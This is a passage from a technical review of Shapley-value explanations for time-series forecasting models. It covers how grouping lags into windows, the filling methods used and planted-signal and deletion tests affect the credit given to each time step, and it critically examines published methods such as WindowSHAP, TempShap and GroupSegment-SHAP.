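### Correlated lags produce terms of their own

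The terms depend on the filling method as well as the model. In the earlier example, a linear model forecasts 0.8 times lag 1, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.8, and all three lags equal 1. Under conditional filling, lag 1 receives 0.39 and the two older lags together receive 0.41. Grouping the older lags into one window reduces their combined credit to 0.32 and raises lag 1's to 0.48. The model has no interactions, but conditional filling creates a term of 0.512 for the three lags together because each lag carries some of the same information as the others.

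*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) compared group credits with summed credits under conditional filling, using simulations of ten inputs in three or five groups. The two agreed for linear models with uncorrelated inputs, even when the model also multiplied pairs of inputs from different groups. The gap grew with the correlation, but it stayed small when inputs were strongly correlated within groups, at 0.87, and only weakly correlated between them.

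One result from Jullum and colleagues does not fit the derivation. A model with nonlinear interactions between pairs of inputs in different groups showed a large gap even when the inputs were independent. The gap should be zero because there are no terms beyond pairs in that case. They estimated each coalition's value from 1,000 random draws, and the gap may reflect error in those estimates.

### Cancellation and boundaries

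Equal spreading can distort credit even without interactions. For example, four time steps, numbered from oldest to newest, might add 5, −5, 1 and 1 to the output.

| Players | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 5 | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| Windows {1,2} and {3,4} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Windows {1}, {2,3} and {4} | 5 | −2 | −2 | 1 |

With windows {1,2} and {3,4}, the two largest effects disappear, and the output seems to depend only on the recent steps. With windows {1}, {2,3} and {4}, the first effect reappears in full, but step 3 receives −2 although it raises the output by 1. All three rows add up to 2, so checking local accuracy would not reveal either problem.

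A model that responds to the change between two readings should show large opposite effects on neighbouring steps. The window's credit of zero correctly describes the effect of replacing both readings together, but it does not mean that each reading has zero effect.

Nayebi and colleagues argue that cancellation is an advantage because, when neighbouring steps have nearly equal and opposite credits, a window credit close to zero shows that the stretch is insignificant. This is reasonable if the opposite credits are sampling noise, but not if the model subtracts one reading from the other. An analyst can distinguish the two cases by splitting the window into single steps and repeating the estimate with several random seeds. The signs of the credits will change between runs if they are noise and stay the same if the model is subtracting.

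Dynamic WindowSHAP does not reliably find such a contrast. In the four-step example, it starts with a single window whose credit is 2. With a threshold of 0.5, it splits this window into {1,2} with a credit of 0 and {3,4} with a credit of 2, and then splits {3,4}. It never splits {1,2}, because that window's credit never exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold to zero, allowing more windows or using absolute values would not help. In an additive model, the credit of {1,2} stays at zero however the other windows are split. Interactions among three or more lags could change it when another window splits, but they are not guaranteed to.

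### Alternatives to equal spreading

Some evaluations give every step its window's whole credit $\phi_W$ instead of an equal share. As *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* points out, the credits in a window of length $|W|$ then add up to $|W|\,\phi_W$. The choice can reverse a ranking when windows differ in length. Suppose a ten-step window has a credit of 1 and a one-step window has a credit of 0.5. The steps of the long window rank first if each gets the whole credit (1 against 0.5), but last if they share it equally (0.1 against 0.5). When all windows have the same length, both rules give the same ranking.

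Dividing by length still gives every step in a window equal credit. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* mentions a more informative option for grouped inputs, the Owen value, which averages only over orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. It divides each set term equally among the windows the set touches, then divides each window's share equally among that window's lags in the set. For the alarm with windows {1,2,3} and {4}, the Owen value gives 1/4 to each of lags 1 and 2, nothing to lag 3 and 1/2 to lag 4. In the additive example, it recovers 5, −5, 1 and 1 whatever the windows.

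The extra detail requires more model runs. With one variable and twelve windows of ten hours, an exact Owen value for a single hour averages over $2^{11} \times 2^{9}$ combinations, or about a million. An analyst could reduce the number of runs by sampling orders or by computing hourly values only within the few windows that matter most.

### What sliding windows do to a single effect

Sliding WindowSHAP avoids a fixed boundary by averaging over overlapping windows, but it gives credit to steps that have no effect. Suppose only the last of four steps matters, adding 1 to the output. Windows of two steps with a stride of one cover steps {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, and their credits are 0, 0 and 1. Step 3 therefore receives some credit because it shares a window with step 4.

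| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shares from the windows covering the step | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Average of the shares | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A quarter of the effect disappears because the last step lies in only one window, while its neighbour lies in two and averages a share of 0.5 with a share of 0. In the previous section, an effect in the middle of three steps was too large for the same reason.

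These edge effects are stronger with longer windows. In a long series with windows of ten steps and a stride of one, an effect of 1 at lag 1 produces credits of 0.1 at lag 1, 0.05 at lag 2, 0.033 at lag 3 and so on, for a total of only 0.29. An effect of 1 at lag 10 gives 0.1 to each of lags 1 to 10 and smaller amounts to older lags, for a total of 1.45. A reader would conclude that the ten most recent values matter equally, although nine of them have no effect. An effect far from both ends keeps its correct total of 1 but is spread over 19 steps. The method loses the most credit at the newest values, which forecasting models often depend on heavily.

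Interactions can break local accuracy even when each window holds one step and no credit is spread across steps. At each position, all the steps outside the window form one player. In the alarm example, lags 1, 2 and 4 therefore each split the term with one other player and receive 1/2, for a total of 1.5. Rescaling the credits to add up to 1 would give each lag the correct 1/3 here. With longer windows, rescaling would correct the sum but leave some credit on steps that have no effect.

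### What windows gain

The most direct benefit of using windows is a smaller calculation. Jullum and colleagues report that merging 50 inputs into five groups reduces the computation for exact Shapley values by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. A single series of 120 hourly values has far too many coalitions to evaluate, but twelve ten-hour windows have only 4,096, which many models can run in full, eliminating sampling noise.

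When sampling is still necessary, grouping lags into windows reduces the noise. Adding 120 lags one at a time takes 121 model runs, while adding twelve windows takes 13, so the same computing time covers about nine times as many random orders. This cuts the typical error to about a third if a single order is equally noisy in both cases.

Windows can also remove some of the sampling error. *TempShap* adds the cells in a random order, then in the reverse order, and averages the two results. Each cell in a pair comes after the other in exactly one of the two orders, so pairwise terms cause no sampling error. The remaining error comes only from terms for three or more players, which can also make a window's credit differ from the sum of its lags' credits.

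For the alarm, grouping lags into windows reduces sampling noise but biases the credit given to individual lags. With separate lags, averaging an order and its reverse gives lag 1 a credit of 1/2 if it comes first or last among the three important lags, and 0 if it comes between the other two. The true average is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.24. With windows {1,2,3} and {4}, the term involves only two players, so every pair of orders gives exactly 1/2 to each window. Dividing the first window's credit equally among its three lags gives lag 1 a credit of 1/6, which is 1/6 too low however many orders the analyst samples. With separate lags, the typical error is 1/6 after only two pairs of orders, and more pairs reduce it further.

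Models vary widely in how much sampling they need. *TempShap* reports that with 32 pairs of orders, the relative error in cell credits was about 4% for a recurrent network on climate data, but 36% for a Transformer (a network based on attention) on exchange rates. For a linear forecaster, one pair was enough for exact credits. Grouping could make the exchange-rate explanation considerably more precise, but would do little for the climate one.

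Nayebi and colleagues also argue that windows depend on one another less than single steps do. How much less depends on how quickly the series changes. If neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further hour, the averages of two adjacent ten-hour windows have a correlation of 0.29. If neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.98, the averages have a correlation of 0.88. In both cases, the last hour of one window and the first hour of the next are as strongly correlated as any other neighbouring hours.

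Windows also reduce the number of artificial jumps in the model's input. *ShapeX* (2025), which groups time steps by recurring shapes, warns that replacing a segment with zeros or averages creates abrupt changes at its edges, so the missing segment can still influence the model. When 120 time steps are added one at a time in random order, the input has, on average, about 40 places where a real value meets a filled-in one. With twelve windows, it has about four. These remaining edges can still affect a model that responds to sudden changes, and they always fall at the boundaries the analyst chose.

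A few window credits are easier to read than hundreds of small ones. When lags are strongly dependent, conditional filling divides their joint contribution into many small credits, as Jullum and colleagues note, and a reader may miss that the stretch as a whole is important. Nayebi and colleagues show this with one patient's heart rate in a model that predicts death in intensive care. KernelSHAP assigned positive and negative credits to scattered hours. Dynamic WindowSHAP produced two windows, of which the earlier counted towards survival and the later, when the heart rate was higher, counted towards death. The two windows are easier to discuss with a doctor, but the model may still respond to variation within each one.

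### Choosing a length

If exact credits for single lags are practical to compute, there is no computational reason to use windows. TreeSHAP computes these credits for lag tables, and an analyst can add them up within each window for display. The sum can differ from the window's own Shapley value when three or more lags interact, but the single-lag credits remain available, and unused lags get no credit under marginal filling.

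Sampling noise should determine the window length when the model is slow or has thousands of cells. Repeating an explanation with different random seeds shows whether the credits are stable enough for the intended comparison. To tell whether the last six hours matter more than the previous six, for example, the difference in their credits should be clearly larger than the variation between runs. Lengthening the windows further once the credits are stable enough loses detail for little benefit.

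If the main concern is unrealistic combinations of real and filled-in values, a reasonable window length is the time it takes for the correlation between steps to fade. When neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.8, it falls to about 0.1 after ten steps. At 0.98, this takes 114 steps, which is almost all of a 120-hour record. With windows that long, the attributions would carry no information about timing, so a better filling method is the more useful remedy.

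If the reader will act on known periods, such as nursing shifts or trading days, the windows should match those periods, even if they differ in length. Shorter windows are needed when the model may respond to differences between neighbouring values, or when two important lags could fall in the same window and be impossible to separate.

Published results give only rough guidance on window length. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* found that the number of segments affects explanation quality more than the method used to place them. Kim and Park varied the minimum segment length from 4 to 16 steps on power-transformer data and scored the explanations with a deletion test. The score was highest at 10 steps and only about 8% lower at the worst setting. But an average over many series can hide large changes in a single explanation, such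 as the sign change at step 3 in the additive example.

Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping and recommend trying several groupings on the same prediction. A simple way to do this with time windows is to shift every boundary by half a window and recalculate the credits. If the credit for a stretch keeps its sign and approximate size, the boundaries are probably not responsible for the result. If it changes sharply, splitting the windows on either side of the boundary will show which steps are responsible.

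## Tests on data where the important lags are known

In real series, the lags that matter are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation is right. Researchers therefore test explanations on generated series whose outcome depends on chosen lags, or on models simple enough for the exact credits to be calculated. Shapley values for single cells have done well in these tests. But the tests are easier than most real series, and each method tends to do best on data that suit the units it assigns credit to. There seems to be no published direct test of TreeSHAP on planted lags.

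### What counts as a correct answer

A planted signal is a dependence that the researcher builds into the data. For example, the outcome might equal the fifteenth most recent value plus noise, with every other value random. If a model forecasts this series well, the attribution method should assign most of the credit to that value. Because the test covers both the training and the attribution method, if most of the credit goes to other values, the method may have failed or the model may have learned something else.

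A linear model removes this ambiguity, because the coefficient formula given earlier yields the exact marginal credits, whatever process generated the data. Villani and colleagues derived such formulas for several standard time-series models. But a linear model has no interactions, so a sampling method gets the exact answer from a single ordering of the inputs. Comparing a method's output with the exact credits can therefore reveal a programming error, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on a neural network.

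Correlation between lags makes planted signals harder to interpret, because a model can rely on a neighbour of the planted lag and forecast almost as well. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that in boosted trees, a new random seed, learning rate or tree depth can swap correlated columns in the SHAP ranking with little effect on accuracy. It attributes much of this instability to each tree fitting the errors of the trees before it, so that early choices between similar columns can concentrate the credit on one of them. A ranking that misses the planted lag may therefore describe the trees correctly.

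### How TempShap scores cells

*TempShap* treats every cell as a player and divides up the reduction in squared forecast error instead of the forecast. The method starts with every cell at its variable's training mean and restores the real values one at a time in random orders, each paired with its reverse. A cell's credit is the average reduction in error when its real value is restored.

With 24 time steps and 14 variables there are 336 cells, so each order takes 337 model runs. Each run returns the forecasts for all future steps, so separate credits can be computed for each step without extra runs. The changes in error along any order add up to the total reduction in error, so the credits do too, even after one order.

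Linear forecasters show how these credits relate to ordinary ones. Let $q_c$ be the change in the forecast when cell $c$ takes its real value, $e_0$ the error when all cells are at their means, and $e_1$ the error when all are real. One order and its reverse are enough to give the exact credit here, which works out as

$$\phi_c = q_c\,(e_0 + e_1).$$

Suppose the forecast from the means is 10 and two cells change it by +3 and −1, to 12. If the outcome is 14, the errors are 4 and 2 and the credits are 18 and −6. If the outcome is 8, the errors are −2 and −4 and the credits are −18 and 6. The credits change sign, although the model and its inputs are the same, because the first cell moves the forecast towards 14 and away from 8, while the second does the opposite.

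*TempShap* checked its estimates of ordinary forecast credits against an exact formula, using DLinear, a model that makes linear forecasts from a moving average and the remainder. The estimated credits had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact ones on climate, power-transformer and exchange-rate data. An alternative estimator, which considers only coalitions among related cells, reached 0.87 to 0.99. A perfect score is expected for a linear model, so it confirms the implementation but does not test the sampling.

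A more demanding nonlinear test used only two variables and six time steps, so a computer could evaluate all 4,096 coalitions of the 12 variable-time cells. The method's estimate of the centre of the important time steps matched the exact value of 2.54. Its ranking of the cells had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the exact ranking, but most cells had almost no credit, so their order hardly matters.

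### Two planted signals

The main tests with planted effects use eight variables and 24 time steps, numbered from 0 (oldest) to 23 (newest). *TempShap* trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on 12,000 such series. In the first test, the outcome depended on one variable at steps 8 to 11 and another at steps 16 to 19. The average step, weighted by absolute credit, was 9.7 for the first variable and 17.0 for the second. The true centres were 9.5 and 17.5. In two further tests, the planted effect shrank by 15% with each step further into the future, and the estimated credits shrank in the same way.

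The comparison with other methods used narrower signals, at steps 8 to 10 and 16 to 18. One of these methods, PAX-TS, changes small parts of the series and measures the effect on the forecast, and is not a Shapley method.

| Method | Unit that receives credit | First centre (true value 9) | Second centre (true value 17) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell Shapley values | Cell | 9.4 | 16.4 | 0.5 s |
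| Cell values from related cells only | Cell | 9.7 | 16.3 | 23.6 s |
| PAX-TS | Cell | 9.4 | 15.2 | 0.7 s |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | Group of variables over a segment | 13.0 | 11.5 | 64.2 s |
| WindowSHAP, as run in this test | Time chunk shared by all variables | None | None | 0.2 s |

All the cell methods err towards the middle of the series, as they would if a little credit strayed onto irrelevant steps. If 11% to 16% of each variable's credit were spread evenly over the 24 steps, the centres would move from 9 and 17 to 9.4 and 16.4. A flat profile would have its centre at 11.5, which is the GroupSegment-SHAP figure for the second signal.

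GroupSegment-SHAP places its boundaries at abrupt changes, but in this data each variable's values are independent from one step to the next and their distribution never changes. The variables also come in two correlated blocks, which the method is designed to merge into groups. The test therefore shows that the method can miss a brief signal in a series without distinct periods, but not how it performs when such periods exist.

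The WindowSHAP result is even less informative. Nayebi and colleagues define a window as a stretch of one variable, but here each chunk covered all eight variables. Judging by the number of model runs, there were eight chunks of three steps each. Attributions to these chunks could show two important periods but not which variable mattered in either, so the comparison gives no centres.

Giving each variable its own three-step windows would make 64 players, a third of the number of cells. For a linear model that used only the planted values, these windows would put the centres at about 8.8 and 17.2, close to the truth, even though every window would spread credit to its irrelevant steps. The comparison therefore doesn't test WindowSHAP as its designers intended, and the centre is a poor measure of how sharply a method locates a signal.

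The centre of a profile is also a weak measure of stability, because a flat profile will have a stable centre even if the credits of individual cells change considerably. On real data, most of the profiles in *TempShap* were nearly flat, with centres between 11.4 and 14.3. Replacing the training means with marginal draws moved the centres by at most 1.4 steps, and conditional filling moved them by about one step or less in eight of nine cases.

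Kim and Park ran a comparison with the opposite bias. They divided 12 variables into four groups and 100 time steps into five segments, then made the outcome depend on one or two of the resulting blocks. They scored each method by the number of cells shared by the true and highlighted regions, divided by the number of cells in either. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 0.403, and SequenceSHAP, which divides time into segments common to all variables, averaged 0.324. WindowSHAP, TSHAP, TimeSHAP and KernelSHAP scored between 0.080 and 0.085.

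Kim and Park acknowledge that blocks of this shape may favour their method. WindowSHAP and TSHAP also had identical scores in all three versions of the test, which suggests that they ran so similarly that their differences disappeared. In a harder version, the relevant group of variables changed partway through the series. Recomputing the groups within each segment raised the score from 0.531 to 0.545, an increase smaller than the standard deviation of either result.

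In both comparisons, the winning method had players that resembled the planted signal. This gives analysts some reason to prefer cells when they expect a few isolated lags to matter, and groups when they expect several variables to act together over a long stretch. Neither result shows which pattern is more common in real series.

### Signals with a delayed effect

A value may matter only some time after it occurs. In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023) tested whether attribution methods handle this, using three random series with occasional spikes. The label changes from 0 to 1 after the first spike in one of the series, either immediately or two steps later, so exactly one value is responsible. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if that value always ranks first.

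| Method | Immediate effect | Delayed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.426 | 0.465 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |

FIT measures how much a value changes the prediction at the same time step, so it misses the effect, which appears two steps later. Augmented feature occlusion, which replaces values with realistic alternatives, fails for the same reason. Leung and colleagues' method, WinIT, also measures the effect on later predictions. Its score rose sharply as the window of predictions it covered grew to three steps, just long enough to include the delay, and then levelled off.

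GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values from the model's gradients, was unaffected by the delay but less precise. The responsible spike had an average rank of 2.7, and gradient methods also highlighted later spikes that had no effect on the label. A Shapley method can credit a delayed cause only if the analyst explains the prediction that the cause eventually changed.

### Two copies of the same information

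*TempShap* runs the test mentioned in the previous section on two near-copies of the signal behind the outcome. It varies the correlation between the copies and compares their share of the joint value under Shapley values and under leave-one-out. Leave-one-out, the simplest alternative, removes one cell at a time from the full input.

| Correlation between the copies | Cell Shapley values | Leave-one-out |
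|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% ± 8 | 50% ± 3 |
| 0.80 | 109% ± 10 | 42% ± 8 |
| 0.20 | 72% ± 47 | 84% ± 32 |

A simple model explains the 50%. Suppose the outcome and both copies equal $s$, the copies have mean 0, and the model averages them. Removing one copy halves the forecast and gives a squared error of $s^2/4$, while removing both gives $s^2$. Leave-one-out therefore assigns each copy a quarter of the joint value, or half in total. In a Shapley calculation, a copy reduces the error by $3s^2/4$ if it joins first and by $s^2/4$ if it joins second. The average is $s^2/2$ per copy, so the two copies together receive the full value.

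The 347% that the copies receive when whole histories are the players has a standard deviation of 124 points across training runs. It is consistent with local accuracy, which fixes only the total for all eight variables, so two of them can receive more than their joint value if others receive negative credit.

As the previous section showed, changing the players changes how a term involving several cells is split. Suppose the terms that involve only the two copies add up to 10, and another term of −8 involves nine cells of one copy and one cell of an irrelevant variable. Removing both copies eliminates all of these terms, so the copies' joint value is 2. With cells as players, the copies get nine tenths of the −8, for a total of 2.8, or 140% of their joint value. With whole variables as players, they get half of the −8, for a total of 6, or 300%. The irrelevant variable gets −0.8 in the first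 case and −4 in the second, so the attributions sum to 2 in both.

A trained network could contain many such terms. *TempShap* also points out that removing one copy's entire history creates very unrealistic input, because one variable is constant while its near-duplicate still varies. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of dividing credit differently.

The three percentages measure different things. Leave-one-out is the relevant measure for deciding whether to disconnect one of two duplicate sensors, because the other will still be there. The cell credits are more useful for judging what the two sensors contribute together, which helps Shapley rankings in some deletion tests. But no axiom guarantees that the cell credits will match the joint value, so the 104% is an experimental result for one kind of network.

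### Recovering the lags of an autoregression

The planted signals in *TempShap* have no correlation over time. Cardenas and colleagues tested a more typical series, in which each value depends on earlier ones:

$$y_t = 0.4\,y_{t-1} + 0\,y_{t-2} - 0.5\,y_{t-3} + \text{noise}.$$

The generated data had 1,000 values, and the last 200 were used for testing. One forecaster was an automatically selected ARMA model, a linear model of past values and past random shocks. The other was a two-layer LSTM with nine lags as input.

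The autorelevance function measures a lag's relevance by replacing that lag, keeping all the others, and recording how much the forecast or its squared error changes. The partial autorelevance function calculates each lag's Shapley value for the reduction in squared error, averaged over the test data, and rescales the values to add up to 1. In the main results, both functions replace absent lags with the model's own one-step forecasts.

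Lags 1 and 3 ranked highest for both forecasters. With the ARMA model, the autorelevance of lag 2 was close to zero, as it should be. The partial version also gave small values to some other lags, but these values are not necessarily errors. If lag 1 is absent, an accurate model fills it with 0.4 times lag 2 minus 0.5 times lag 4, so lags 2 and 4 influence the forecast even though their own coefficients are zero. A lag with a coefficient of zero should get a value of zero under marginal filling, but not necessarily under this method.

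A second series was generated from the same equation plus past shocks with coefficients of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. In terms of past values alone, this process has coefficients of about 0.60, 0.28 and −0.70 for the first three lags, so lag 2 should now have some relevance. Lag 2 did have some relevance in the ARMA model, and lags 1 and 3 again ranked highest for both forecasters.

In a third, nonlinear series, the outcome depended on lags 1, 12 and 13, and the sign of lag 12 determined the strength of each effect. In a convolutional network with 48 input lags, these three had the highest relevance. Filling in absent lags with the model's forecasts produced clearer results here than using a linear regression.

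The substitutes are only as good as the forecaster, so Cardenas and colleagues qualify their results on monthly airline passengers. On that data, the standard linear model highlights lags 1, 12 and 13, while a neural network adds lag 9. They describe the network as the weaker forecaster, but its test error in their table is lower (0.51 against 0.57), so forecast quality does not obviously explain the extra lag.

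These simulations are closer to real forecasting than isolated signals, but each result comes from one generated series. The test of success was whether the expected lags stood out, not how close each credit was to an exact value. The results therefore support using the functions to identify important lags more than to interpret the precise size of each credit.

### When the correct answer depends on the definition

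*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* computes its reference attributions by applying SHAP to the process that generated the data. The artificial series resembles electricity demand, with daily, weekly and yearly cycles and holidays, and the data also include two irrelevant variables. The paper's model, SHAPformer, learns to forecast from incomplete inputs, so it needs no substitutes for the values left out.

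SHAPformer's average credits were close to the reference, except that the month received too little. The SHAP library's Permutation Explainer, applied to a standard Transformer, gave credits that differed from the reference for past demand, hour of day and day of week. The two models forecast almost equally well, with errors of 0.060 and 0.059. Because past demand also reflects the daily and weekly cycles, two accurate models can rely on it to different degrees. The two methods differ in both the model and the treatment of absent inputs, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference in credits.

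Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested attribution on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for a simplified, chaotic form of convection. They trained a network to predict the system's three variables a short time ahead from their current values. Because the inputs all come from one moment, the experiment tests attribution for a dynamic system but not how credit is divided among lags.

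Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate how the true future state responds to each current value, without using the network. They built three references from this response:

- the response to a small change in the input;
- that response multiplied by the input's value;
- the response accumulated along a straight line from the average state to the current one, multiplied by the input's difference from its average.

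Correct measures of an input's effect can differ in both size and sign, even for $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = -3$, the response to a small change is −6, that response multiplied by the input is 18, and the contribution relative to zero is 9.

The seven methods tested fell into the same three families. The first contains plain gradients. The second contains gradients multiplied by the input and three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network's layers. The third contains exact Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the line from a baseline to the input. Excluding one version of relevance propagation that discards negative contributions, the sizes of the credits correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with references from other families. The signs agreed 90% to 100% of the time with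 the matching reference and 65% to 76% of the time with the others.

So a low score against a known answer may mean only that the method measures something different. This applies even to the Shapley values here, because their reference accumulates responses along a line instead of averaging over coalitions. Three inputs form only eight coalitions, so running the equations from the eight corresponding starting states would give the system's own Shapley values, a stricter reference.

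Higgs and colleagues also found that accurate forecasts did not guarantee accurate explanations. Six of the seven methods agreed better with the matching reference where the system stretches small disturbances much more in one direction than in others, even though forecast errors were slightly larger there. In calmer regions, small errors hardly grow, so a network can forecast well without having learned how each input affects the result. Low forecast error alone therefore does not show that a network has learned a planted signal.

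### Planted tests of tree models

Published tests on tree models cover parts of the problem. In *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, Zhao and Ma (2025) trained a LightGBM model to imitate forecasts of daily sales for 70 store departments from AutoGluon, which combines many forecasting models. They then added an artificial price with a known effect, retrained the LightGBM model and applied TreeSHAP. The TreeSHAP values for price had a correlation of 0.961 with the true effects.

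This is good evidence that TreeSHAP can follow a single strong input, but that input was a price, not one of many similar lags. Correlation also ignores scale, and the credits differed in scale from the true effects. Zhao and Ma caution against extending the result to the other inputs or to interactions.

A simpler example in the SHAP library's documentation, *Fitting a Linear Simulation with XGBoost*, generates 10,000 rows with ten independent inputs and a linear outcome, so the ideal credits are known. It starts with single-split trees. Each tree uses only one column, so split order cannot matter and both TreeSHAP variants agree if the background is the training data. With independent inputs and single splits, the example does not test the conditions under which the variants diverge.

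*Collinearity-aware Explainability for Time-series Forecasting* tests the setting closest to lag tables, using artificial series with known drivers and three kinds of model, including a random forest. Refitting the models with small differences changed the SHAP rankings of individual lags. Grouping neighbouring lags into blocks made the rankings more stable, raising the rank correlation between refits by up to 0.23 for tree models, but a stable ranking can still be wrong.

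*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* proposes another way to stabilise rankings: averaging interventional TreeSHAP credits over a varied set of models, so that the models' arbitrary choices between correlated columns tend to cancel out. The average better reflects which inputs are useful in the data, but an auditor explaining one deployed model should use that model's own credits.

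A researcher could test TreeSHAP directly by generating an autoregressive series, training boosted trees on ten lags and calculating the exact marginal credits from all 1,024 coalitions against a fixed set of background rows. Interventional TreeSHAP should match these credits exactly when given the same rows, so any credit it gave to the wrong lags would come from the trees or the background data. The difference between path-dependent TreeSHAP's credits and the exact ones would measure the error caused by its use of training counts. Repeating the test with stronger correlation between neighbouring values would show when that error becomes large enough to change the ranking of lags.

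## Tests that delete or replace parts of real series

On real series, most researchers judge an explanation by removing the values it ranks highest and measuring how much the model's output or error changes. If the change is large, the ranking was probably good. Window-based methods have done well in several of these tests, but the scores depend heavily on what replaces the removed values. In one comparison, changing the replacement reduced the number of wins from 24 out of 27 to 3.

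### How a deletion test works

The researcher ranks cells, time steps or segments by credit, replaces the top few per cent with substitute values and runs the model again. Repeating this with more and more of the series produces a curve that should fall steeply at first if the ranking is good. An insertion test instead starts from the substitutes and restores the real values in order of rank.

Almost any replacement disturbs a model, so a steep fall proves little by itself. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use a score that compares two orders of deletion:

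$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(q_i^{\text{least important first}} - q_i^{\text{most important first}}\bigr).$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of the originally predicted class after $i$ of $m$ deletion steps. The score lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means the ranking does no better than its reverse.

Some tests record the change in the model's error instead of the change in its output, so the score depends on the true outcome. If the model misclassified a series, deleting the values responsible can correct the mistake, and a good explanation then gets a bad score. Le Nguyen and Ifrim avoid error-based scores for this reason.

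### The replacement value is an assumption about time

The earlier example of a trending series shows how much the replacement matters. The model forecasts 2 × lag 1 − lag 2. Lag 1 is 150 and lag 2 is 149, and their training means are 100 and 99. Suppose lag 1 has always been 1 above lag 2, so either lag predicts the other exactly.

| Deleted | Forecast with training means | Forecast with conditional means |
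|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 151 |
| Lag 1 | 51 | 151 |
| Lag 2 | 201 | 151 |
| Both | 101 | 101 |

When training means replace the deleted values, deleting lag 1 has a large effect, twice that of deleting lag 2. When conditional means replace them, deleting either lag alone has no effect, because the other lag supplies the missing value. The first test measures how the model reacts when one reading suddenly drops to its long-run average. The second measures how much information is lost that the rest of the series cannot supply.

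A test can also favour a method that fills in absent values the same way the test does. The loan-default experiment described earlier was an extreme case, because it set features to the same means that defined the marginal credits. TimeSHAP fills in absent cells with training averages, so a deletion test that uses averages suits it better than one that uses realistic substitutes.

Unrealistic replacements also make it hard to tell why a forecast gets worse. If a replacement makes a reading drop by 50 overnight and the forecast gets much worse, the cause may be the lost information or the strange input. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw of attribution by masking or substitution. The problem is not specific to time series. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, describes research in which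 the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the replacement value.

### WindowSHAP's original evaluation

Nayebi and colleagues published their evaluation in 2023, before most of this criticism. They trained a recurrent network on each of three clinical datasets and explained its predictions for 50 randomly chosen test samples from each.

| Data | Samples | Time steps | Variables | Predicted outcome |
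|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-injury hospital records | 900 | 120 hours | 62 | Poor recovery after six months |
| Bedside monitoring of brain-injury patients | 5,816 | 360 steps of 10 seconds | 8 | A spell of high pressure in the skull |
| MIMIC-III intensive-care records | 22,988 | 48 hours | 26 | Death within the next 48 hours |

The WindowSHAP paper uses two tests to compare the three versions of WindowSHAP with KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP. The perturbation test takes every value whose relevance exceeds a chosen percentile and replaces it with the maximum of the series minus that value. The sequence test replaces an interval starting at each highly ranked value with the mean of the series. In both tests, the score is the model's loss after the replacement divided by its original loss, so a higher score is better.

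On the bedside data, the loss rose more than twice as much with WindowSHAP's rankings as with the baselines'. On the brain-injury hospital records, WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP did not differ significantly, though both beat KernelSHAP. On MIMIC-III, KernelSHAP did slightly better in the sequence test. Nayebi and colleagues argue that WindowSHAP is still worth using there because it is faster, and the 80% cut in processor time does not depend on either test.

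Both replacements rest on doubtful assumptions about clinical series. If a patient's heart rate peaks at 100, the perturbation test turns a reading of 90 into 10 and leaves a reading of 50 unchanged. The sequence test can detect the importance of departures from a patient's average, but not of the average itself. If a patient's heart rate stays at 120 all day, the mean is also 120, so the test changes nothing, even if the constantly high rate is the reason the model predicts death.

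Sampling noise may also have weakened the KernelSHAP baseline. With the SHAP library's default number of coalitions, KernelSHAP would have had about 2.3 coalitions per player on the hospital records, 2.7 on the bedside data and 3.6 on MIMIC-III, where it did best. Part of WindowSHAP's lead could therefore come from having fewer credits to estimate. This is a benefit of windows, but it would shrink if more coalitions were sampled.

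Windows may also have a built-in advantage. Each window's credit is spread equally over its steps, so the test tends to delete neighbouring steps together. When hours are ranked singly, the test deletes scattered values, and the hours on either side still indicate to the model roughly what those values were.

### Eight ways of cutting a series into segments

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* compared equal-length segments with segments whose boundaries were set by seven algorithms that look for change points in the data. The study covered four classifiers and five datasets, ranging from hand movements of 150 steps to star brightness curves of 4,767 steps. It also compared two backgrounds for filling in absent segments, zeros and the average training series.

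In most combinations of dataset and classifier, neither the segmentation method nor the background made much difference. Equal-length segments usually did at least as well as the alternatives, and they require no computation. The study concludes that the number of segments matters more than the method. Its reported results vary the method, the background and the replacement values but not the number of segments, so the finding that the method matters little has more support than the claim about the number.

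The study also presents equal spreading as a new normalisation, although WindowSHAP already used it. Equal spreading improved scores in most cases, especially on the star data and eye-movement recordings, where the algorithms produced segments of very uneven length.

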